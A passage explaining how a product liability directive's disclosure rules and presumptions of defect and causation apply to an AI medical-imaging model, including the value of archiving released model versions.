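A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could be important if the evidence is a file of model weights.

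| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
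| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant could not fully prove |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble lists having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty, so the patient wouldn't need a SHAP or Grad-CAM analysis to benefit from the presumption in the last row. A heatmap could help show that a defect is likely, but tests on similar X-rays would be better evidence because heatmaps often miss the disease even when the label is right.

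The disclosure rule gives developers a strong reason to archive every version they release. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is less clear what happens if a developer deleted the model before any dispute arose. A developer that kept the version can run the patient's X-ray through it again and test whether the alleged defect affected the result. Without that version, the developer would have to rebut the presumption with general accuracy figures, which do not show what the model did with that X-ray.
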